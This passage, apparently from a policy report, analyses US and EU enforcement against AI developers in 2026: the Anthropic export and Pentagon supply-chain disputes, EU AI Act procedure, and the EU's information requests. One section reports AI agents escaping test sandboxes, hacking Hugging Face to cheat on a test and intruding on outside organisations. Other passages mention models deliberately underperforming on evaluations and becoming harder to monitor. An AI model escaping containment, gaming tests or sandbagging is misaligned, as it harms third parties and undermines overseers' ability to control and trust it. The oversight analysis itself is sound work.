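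Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff help with testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a common industry standard.

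The government therefore got continuing access to information about future models without having to prove that the order was lawful. That access was arguably worth more to it than the repair of one bypass. Anthropic got its products back and avoided a finding against it, much as JPMorgan did by settling with the FCA. But JPMorgan's settlement at least produced a long public notice of the facts.

The episode could make other developers either more or less open with the government. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme, which gives them a reason to show officials a model before release. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode might instead discourage them from being transparent. Anthropic had taken part in testing before the release and still lost its product for 19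 days. Developers will share more if they expect that reporting a weakness will usually lead to a deadline for fixing it, and to a shutdown only in the worst cases.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

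The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different rules on notice. One, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers military purchasing. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult purchasing officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also notify Congress beforehand, but does not have to warn the supplier.

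Section 4713 of Title 41 normally requires the agency to tell a supplier that it is considering an exclusion, disclose as much of the basis as security allows, and give the supplier 30 days to reply. The agency must then consider the reply and, as under section 3252, find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If there is an urgent national security need, the agency can act first and complete these steps as soon as practicable afterwards. This exception resembles an ordinary interim measure, but the same official decides both whether the matter is urgent and whether the supplier is a risk.

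Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, while its other claims belonged in a trial court. It sued in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and blocked the wider government ban while the case continued. The government appealed a week later, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

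In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. By then the government had submitted its administrative record, the file of documents meant to justify its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record "slim".

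The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains important AI technology during a war. The judges agreed to decide the case quickly.

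At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer relied on the rule about less intrusive measures. The lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the military's needs, the Pentagon could stop buying it instead of applying a damaging label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic had defeated one designation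 but remained subject to the other.

The government's argument has some force. A company that trains a model can change how the model behaves, and a customer may struggle to detect the change. The Pentagon also knew that Anthropic objected to some lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticizes Lin's decision on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over how the military uses an essential product creates uncertainty about whether the product will work when needed.

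All AI developers, including the rivals of Anthropic that the Pentagon still buys from, can influence their own models. Anthropic differed from those rivals in that it had openly refused certain terms. A supplier planning sabotage would have had better reason to sign the contract and say nothing. If an open refusal counts as evidence of risk, suppliers will have a reason to hide their reservations, and the Pentagon will know less about its suppliers.

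### What a court can check

The two courts considered different kinds of evidence. Lin could assess the government's motive from what officials had said and done, without deciding how Claude works. Her task was similar to that of the judge in the Tesla case, where the main evidence was public. Whether Anthropic could secretly alter a model used by the military is a technical question, and the company and the Pentagon each know only part of the answer.

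A judge does not need technical expertise to check whether officials made the specific written findings that the statutes require and whether they seriously considered less intrusive measures. A judge can also decide whether "export" includes remote access, and whether a rule about certain countries can justify a worldwide order. Courts may be becoming more willing to rule on such questions. Donohue (2026) finds that American courts have grown less ready to defer to the government on matters that touch on national security.

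A thin record can count against the government, much as silence can count against a company. Secrecy is a much less convincing innocent explanation for a thin record when the government can show classified documents to the judge in private. If the record is still thin after that, the judge can reasonably suspect that the government had little evidence to include.

When a judge sees evidence in private, the company isn't there to point out what is missing. If a judge had seen only Amazon's report, with an official explaining that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a software weakness, the judge would probably have been alarmed. Anthropic's best reply was that eight other models could do the same, and a judge would be unlikely to think of that without hearing from the company. Letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence on the company's behalf would help, but the lawyer would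 also need a technical expert who could see it.

Some of the disputed facts are also narrow enough to test. For Fable 5, an outside expert could have tried the bypass on a range of tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. If the bypass failed on nearly all of them, officials would have had little basis for claiming that it unlocked the model's full abilities. In the Pentagon dispute, the expert could examine whether Anthropic can change or switch off a model on military systems without the military's agreement, and whether the military would notice. Both tests would need Anthropic's cooperation, and a refusal would be good evidence against the company.

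Testing cannot establish how likely Anthropic is to misuse its control, or how much risk the military should accept in wartime. Judges have good reason to leave the second question largely to the government, but doing so does not require them to accept the government's account of what the model can do or what Anthropic can do to it.

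## The EU procedure for fining AI model providers

Before the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fines an AI developer, it must send the developer a notice called preliminary findings and allow at least three weeks for a reply. By contrast, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without telling the company what evidence it had.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act calls a model's developer its "provider". If a model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, for example to public security, its provider has extra duties, such as testing the model and assessing the risk. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It does so through its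 AI Office.

The most important articles of the AI Act in a case are Article 91 on requests for information, Article 92 on testing models, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the detailed procedure. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

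### Requests for information and structured dialogue

The Commission would normally start a case by requesting documents. It can ask for the technical records that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A lawyer may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

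The request has to specify what the Commission wants, so its wording strongly affects what the developer hands over. Officials who ask for "the evaluation of the model's hacking abilities" may get one polished report. They should get the failures too if they ask for every hacking test on every version since January, including abandoned tests.

Unlike Ofcom, the Commission cannot interview employees or enter offices under Articles 91 to 93. The AI Office can instead invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access to the model or corrective measures. Before an access request, the dialogue can cover the provider's internal testing and safeguards, which gives officials a chance to hear from engineers who know what the columns in a log mean.

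It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for a misleading statement by an engineer in the dialogue, because Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as formal requests under Article 91. Officials would be wise to repeat their important questions in a formal request, which would also avoid a dispute like the one over what Cruise told California's regulators.

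### Questions that force an admission

EU law limits what the Commission can make a company answer. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), which arose from a cartel investigation, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel a French chemical company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove the case against it. But the Commission could not compel answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, because it had to prove the infringement itself. It could ask who had attended the producers' meetings, but could not demand details of the system for sharing out sales quotas, because any answer would have conceded that such a system existed.

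This limit is not in Article 91 or the implementing regulation. But the court based it on the general rights of the defence in EU law, so it should protect AI developers too.

Under *Orkem*, the Commission could demand a developer's test results, logs and a list of the people who approved a release, but not an explanation of why the developer had released a model with inadequate safeguards. This limit gives little help to a developer whose files are damaging, because it must hand over existing documents. It matters more when nobody wrote the important facts down. If a release went ahead after a failed test and there are no minutes, the Commission can ask who decided and which results they had seen, but the developer can refuse to give a reason that would admit a breach.

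*Orkem* leaves some doubt about requests for new work. For example, the Commission might ask a developer to rerun a test on an old version of a model and report whether that version meets the legal standard. The test result looks like a fact, but the developer's view of whether the model met the standard looks more like an admission. The Commission can avoid the problem by running the test itself.

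### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of national representatives. The first is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information the Office obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. Article 92 does not require the Office to show that the information was insufficient when it uses the second ground.

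Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running, and to have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, which matters when testing for rare harms. At ten conversations a second, it could run three million test conversations in about three and a half days. At one conversation every ten seconds, the same test would take almost a year.

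BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected most strongly to giving outsiders access to a model's weights. Someone who copies the weights can retrain the model for another purpose. BSA cited a RAND report that lists 38 ways attackers could steal or misuse a developer's weights. BSA argued that the AI Office could learn what it needs through a monitored connection or on secure computers that the developer controls.

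The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, supported the wide access. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites the research group METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had limited access and acknowledged that its tests might not detect a model that deliberately performed badly.

Both sides could accept giving an expert access to the weights on the provider's own secure computers. The expert could then study the model's internal activity without taking a copy away. The regulation allows this because it lets the Commission set the conditions of access, but it does not require the Commission to choose the safest workable method.

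Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of the model without safeguards. The final text does not mention them, but if the developer has kept those versions, the Commission could probably get access by asking for the same access that employees have.

Access to hosting infrastructure is harder to define. BSA pointed out that a provider may run its model on another company's computers, and thousands of unrelated people may be running a model whose weights are public. The provider may have no right to let officials into those systems. It should not be fined for failing to give access, since Article 101 requires intention or negligence, but the Commission would still be unable to inspect them.

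### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, a provider that saw officials asking about nerve agents could add a filter within a day.

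CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, replied that the Act itself requires developers to protect the riskiest models against cyberattacks, and that they need logs to do so. Otherwise, a thief who got in during an evaluation might leave no trace. BSA added that, without logs, a provider could not check whether officials had used its source code or weights only for the stated purpose.

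The logs could also matter to the Commission's case. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that disabling the logs could make it harder to prove which steps the evaluators took. If the Commission alleged that a developer's model had a 4% failure rate, the developer would want to know which version the officials had tested, and with which settings and prompts. With its logs off, the developer would depend on the Commission for those details. Developers usually have more information than the Commission, but here the Commission would have more, at least about the tests.

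A complete record is also the only protection against selective evidence. If officials ran 1,000 prompts and cited the 40 worst answers, the provider would need the other 960 to put them in context. The regulation excludes the Commission's "internal documents" from access to the file and does not state whether test transcripts count as internal. A fairer procedure would have an outside body keep a sealed log during the evaluation and give it to both sides with the preliminary findings. The provider could not adapt to the tests while they were running, and the Commission would have better evidence in court.

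### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them from a list it draws up after an open call, or from the scientific panel. CCIA Europe objected to using panel members because the panel also alerts the AI Office to risks, so an expert who had raised an alert might then test whether it was justified. That is a reasonable objection to appointing that particular expert, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint panel members.

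When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Uuk compares this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the previous three years.

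A strict rule on past work for developers could leave the Commission without experts, since many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. Uuk therefore proposed letting experts move straight from a developer to evaluation work until August 2028, with stricter rules after that. Uuk also recommended banning experts from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment ends, but the final regulation does not include this ban.

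A provider may submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This is useful because the provider may know about a tie to a competitor that the Commission has missed. But the observations do not stop the evaluation, and the Commission has grounds to end an appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. A serious doubt about an expert's independence could therefore fall short.

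### Whether the Commission can interpret what it obtains

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The American bank supervisor had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan alone in 2012 and still failed to notice that a risk figure had halved. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that even fewer people outside the unit are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. Christoph also cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

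A small unit can still handle a well-chosen case. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and assess their risks, so officials can sometimes prove a breach by showing that a developer skipped a required test. Showing that a test was too easy takes far more expertise and sometimes requires full access to the model's weights, which is of little use for proving that a test was skipped.

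The Actuarial Association of Europe suggested that the Commission look for experts in statistics and model validation. They would help it judge, for example, whether a developer's sample of 200 prompts was large enough to be likely to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations. The chance that 200 independent prompts would include at least one such failure is only about 18%.

### Corrective measures and commitments

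Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

Commitments can fix a safeguard much sooner than a fine can, but they let the provider avoid a finding about what went wrong. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish an account of the evidence, and the implementing regulation does not require it to publish evaluation results. Uuk had asked for published summaries that left out trade secrets.

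### Opening a case and interim measures

The Commission can use all these powers before it opens proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider may therefore have handed over documents and had its model tested before it knows it faces a formal case.

Proceedings can also begin with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. Such a company may have seen failures that the developer did not report. But it depends on the developer, which could raise prices or cut off access. Uuk recommended keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation protects "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants' identities.

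The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Any step it takes in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, not counting time spent in court. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission sent a request in February 2032, it would have until February 2037. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape a fine by delaying its replies until the time limit passes. Delays could still weaken the case if old model versions are lost in the meantime, and the implementing regulation does not itself require developers to keep them.

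In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, based on evidence that would establish a breach if nobody rebutted it.

CCIA Europe argued that the power to order interim measures against AI models is unlawful because the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not the models inside them. An implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to withdraw a model. But that article does not mention acting on a prima facie finding, and Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission's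 legal position would be stronger if it also made the order a request under Article 93, because a provider that ignores such a request can be fined.

CCIA Europe also complained that the provider has no right to be heard first. The Act partly meets this objection elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that model providers have the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance. That article, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

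If these rules had applied to Anthropic in June 2026, the Commission could have ordered its models offline just as quickly, but it would have had to state its exact grounds, giving Anthropic more to respond to. The implementing regulation does not set an expiry date for interim measures, so a provider would depend on the prompt review. Uuk thought the power too narrow in another respect, because the Commission can use it only before it opens proceedings, although evidence of a serious danger may emerge later.

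### Preliminary findings and the file

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Much of the file will have come from the provider, but the rest may include complaints, tests by competitors and experts' reports.

The full documents go to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The provider hires them and gives the Commission their names in advance. They cannot be the provider's employees. They also cannot show the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, including the provider. If they join the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional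 circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

This arrangement is better than letting a judge see secret evidence that no one on the provider's side can see, as can happen in American export cases. The outside technical experts can look for flaws in a rival's test, but they may not know the provider's model well enough to recognise them. For example, an expert could miss that the rival had tested an old version. One of the provider's engineers might see this at once, but the expert would not be allowed to show the engineer the file.

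The outside advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that the provider can see. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when the document is indispensable to the defence. An owner of the document who disputes what is confidential has a week to object, and the Commission must then wait at least another week before disclosing it. An adviser who received the file on the first day and asked on the seventh might get a version for the client on the 21st day, when the reply could be due.

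CCIA Europe wanted tighter limits on access because the file may contain source code and trade secrets. Its members have interests on both sides, since a company that supplies evidence against a rival wants it kept secret but would want to see such evidence if it were accused. Giving only outside advisers full access is a sensible compromise, as long as the Commission extends the deadline when the advisers need to consult the provider's engineers.

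### The written reply

The provider has at least 21 days to send its representations, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. It can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before then. Ofcom normally allows at least 20 working days, or about four weeks. CCIA Europe wanted a minimum of four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

The reply is limited to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. That is about 39,000 words, so the limit is unlikely to prevent a provider from explaining its case. Annexes do not count if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. These limits make it harder for a provider to overwhelm the Commission with documents, a problem Wagner identified in American procedure. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions in technically complex cases, but the final text contains none.

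Time is a more serious constraint than length. In three weeks, a developer that knows exactly what the Commission did can rerun thousands of automated prompts, but it cannot organise a new trial with human volunteers. When the Commission's findings rely on such a trial, it may have spent a year preparing them, and it should give the developer much longer than the minimum to respond.

The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. BSA argued that written submissions may not be enough for disputes over how a model works and how the developer trained it. It wanted the right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both of which exist in EU competition cases. A hearing officer, rather than the team that wrote the findings, could settle disputes over access to the file.

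The lack of a hearing may hurt the Commission as much as the provider, because Articles 91 to 93 give officials no power to question the provider's engineers. A one-day hearing on the disputed technical points would add some delay, but far less than the 14 months of preparation before the Makena hearing.

For a simple case, such as a missing document, the written reply should be enough. It is less suitable when the outcome depends on why engineers chose one test over another or how they understood a warning.

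### Proof and the fine

The Commission can impose a fine when it "finds" that a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules. The Act does not specify the burden of persuasion, but *Orkem* treats proving an infringement as the Commission's task, and EU courts give a company the benefit of the doubt when they review fines. The Commission therefore has to prove both the breach and at least negligence, and the provider should win if the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive.

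The provider has a separate duty to cooperate. The Commission can fine the provider for refusing a request for documents or access, or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the Commission never proves that the model broke the rules.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for breaking the main rules and for refusing to cooperate. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

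The maximum fine is the same for withholding evidence as for other breaches, which removes one reason to hide evidence. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for either. If the maximum for withholding evidence were 1% of turnover, the company could save up to €200 million by withholding a document that proved a serious breach. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so the shared maximum will deter concealment only if the Commission is willing to impose large fines for it.

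A one-off fine may still not produce the document. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which a company has to keep paying until it complies. But Uuk noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation specified when the Commission could impose them on model providers, or how large they could be. The final regulation does not specify this either, nor does it specify when the Commission may draw an adverse inference from a refusal.

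The Commission investigates the case, writes the findings and makes the decision. Ofcom and the FCA give the decision to someone who took no part in the investigation, but the regulation does not require the Commission to do so. This makes court review more important.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which have "unlimited jurisdiction" over it and can cancel, reduce or increase it. This gives them more power over the penalty than the Upper Tribunal has under the Online Safety Act, and the risk of an increase may discourage weak appeals. The courts have this power only over fines. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw its model, the courts can annul the order if it was unlawful, but they do not replace it.

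The provider may first get to argue its case orally in court, which is late for correcting a technical mistake. By then, the Commission may have spent years defending its reading of a log, and the judges will depend on evidence the two sides collected earlier. If the provider switched off its logs at the Commission's request, a poor record of the tests could make it impossible to establish what happened.

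### What the consultation changed

The Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation between 12 March and 9 April 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft's main provisions, and responses from industry and the Future of Life Institute describe others. The Commission changed several of these provisions before adopting the regulation on 20 July.

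| Subject | March draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Scope of access | No test linking it to the evaluation's purpose | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Provider's logging | Commission may have it disabled and removed | Commission may have it disabled |
| Objections to experts | No formal procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
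| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Phrase deleted, but no deadline added |

Most of these changes help providers, but the declaration of interests addresses one of Uuk's criticisms. The extra week to reply probably helps providers most. Deleting "at any time" matters less, because the Commission can still reopen a case whenever the model's systemic risks change significantly. The actuaries had objected that such a change might be unrelated to the provider's conduct.

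The final text also lets the Commission reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This is useful when the provider holds the evidence, because a provider that hides a bad test result still risks having the case reopened.

### The October draft for AI systems

The regulation covers models, but the public mostly uses them through products such as chatbots and search engines, which the Act calls AI systems. In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission exclusive power over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over those that are, or are part of, the largest online platforms and search engines.

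On 12 October the Commission published a separate draft procedure for these cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that it covers access to the file, business secrets and time limits for fines. The draft would again give the full file only to outside advisers, and investigative steps could restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

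The Commission has stronger powers over these systems than over models alone. According to Rijo, the July amendments let it carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty payments. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model could therefore face an inspection in a case about the chatbot, while the Commission would have to rely on information requests and model access in a case about the model. The same engineers and files might be relevant to both cases, so the Commission's choice of which case to open could affect how much evidence it gets.

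## The EU's first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

The European Commission spent the spring of 2026 asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model the Commission had no power to inspect. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic described the model as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

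The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office relied on voluntary meetings with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and states that it may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

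### The talks over Mythos

Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 40 American companies and some government bodies, then extended access to British financial institutions, according to The Next Web. It held four or five meetings with the Commission, but progress stalled. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access and warned that EU rules were not ready for the new hacking tools.

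Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing that month, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the hearing that her office had analysed Mythos and found "significant capabilities", but that its talks with Anthropic had not led to access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Her office therefore had to base its analysis on what Anthropic and others chose to reveal.

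The Commission could still put some pressure on Anthropic. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission could insist on access from August. OpenAI had also offered the Commission access to its new model, which made Anthropic's refusal look worse, much as in the unravelling that Milgrom described. But Anthropic had an innocent reason for caution, because each additional user of a strong hacking model increases the risk of misuse.

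Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The programme let selected organisations test Anthropic's Mythos model before a wider release. The two sides had not yet agreed on how ENISA would use the model securely when the US Commerce Department barred foreign access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June.

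On 1 July, the day after the department withdrew its order, the Commission confirmed that the offer of access had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not have the latest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

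It is hard to tell whether the Commission's new powers led to ENISA's access. ENISA got access within six weeks of the Commission gaining those powers, but also within eleven weeks of the American order ending. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, had complained in June that the EU was "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the US government could block access overnight.

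ENISA's access gives the AI Office little evidence for a case against Anthropic, because using a model does not reveal the company's internal records.

### The summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

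The Commission depended largely on the companies for this information. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in the outlet's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anthropic published its own account, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies.

Self-reporting had already failed at least once. In May, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. A company may fail to report an incident because it wants to hide it, because it doesn't think the law applies, or because nobody there has noticed it. The Commission cannot tell which reason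 applies without the company's records.

### What the Commission asked in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission said they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The questions varied by company. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 to copyright, and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about security. Similarly, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, said that companies whose models pose a systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

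The Commission has described the subjects only in general terms. The last column of the table lists who outside the company might be able to check an answer.

| Subject | What the Commission wanted to know | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | How the company stops people, or AI, from stealing a model | Security auditors and cloud suppliers, in part |
| Outside evaluators | How much access they get to the company's models | The evaluators |
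| Recommendations | What the company does with outside safety advice | Whoever gave the advice |
| Monitoring | How the company watches the use of a released model | Almost nobody |
| Copyright | How the company follows EU copyright rules, and why it has not published a summary of its training data | Anyone can see that a summary is missing, but not whether a published one is complete |

The questions about evaluators are useful because the evaluators have their own copies of their recommendations. If a company replies that it adopted all the important advice, the AI Office can check with the evaluators. A company can much more easily answer a question about monitoring with a well-written policy that it does not follow. The Commission would need logs and warnings from particular weeks to find out whether the company follows it.

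Sending similar questions to many companies also gives the Commission a standard of comparison, which the FCC lacked when it tried to judge AT&T's costs. Suppose four developers give outside evaluators a month with each new model and a fifth gives them three days. The Commission can ask the fifth to explain the difference without first deciding how long an evaluation should take. The comparison is less useful if all the developers share the same bad practice.

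Mätzler reports that the document's title was "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it does not answer that. This gives a company time to correct an honest mistake, but also lets a reluctant one delay for some weeks.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Virkkunen later said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These questions are close to the subject of the summer incidents, but a general description of a company's test environments would not explain why two of them had failed.

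### The October requests

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Virkkunen had named the two companies in an interview published around 9 October, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

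It was unclear at first whether Virkkunen was naming companies that had received the August requests or announcing new ones. Bloomberg later reported that the requests about the breaches went out in October. By late November, a Commission spokesperson had described four subjects, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
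- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

The Commission had good reason to ask for a count. Anthropic had raised its count from three to four by 9 September. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, but the Commission still needed to know how thoroughly each company had searched. A company that reviewed every test since January and found four incidents gives much stronger evidence than one that reviewed only the tests its staff remembered as strange.

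The Commission can check the developers' answer about effects in the EU with the affected organisations, if it knows who they are. Some may not know that a model entered their systems, so the developers should have to name the organisations as well as count them.

The question about changed practices is factual, so it probably stays within the limit in *Orkem* on making a company admit a breach. The answer also lets the Commission compare the company's old and new practices. If a company added a check in August that would have prevented the July breach, the Commission can ask whether anyone had proposed that check earlier and who turned it down. Companies might hesitate to improve their safeguards if each improvement becomes evidence against them. The Commission could reduce that risk by lowering fines for companies that make prompt repairs.

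The question about monitoring is different because the companies may not know the answer. If a model has become harder to monitor, its developer may be missing some of what it does, and the Commission cannot make companies disclose what they do not know. It might need to pay for research on this or require the companies to do it.

Moving from voluntary documents to formal requests also means that the Commission can fine either company for a misleading answer.

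### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test

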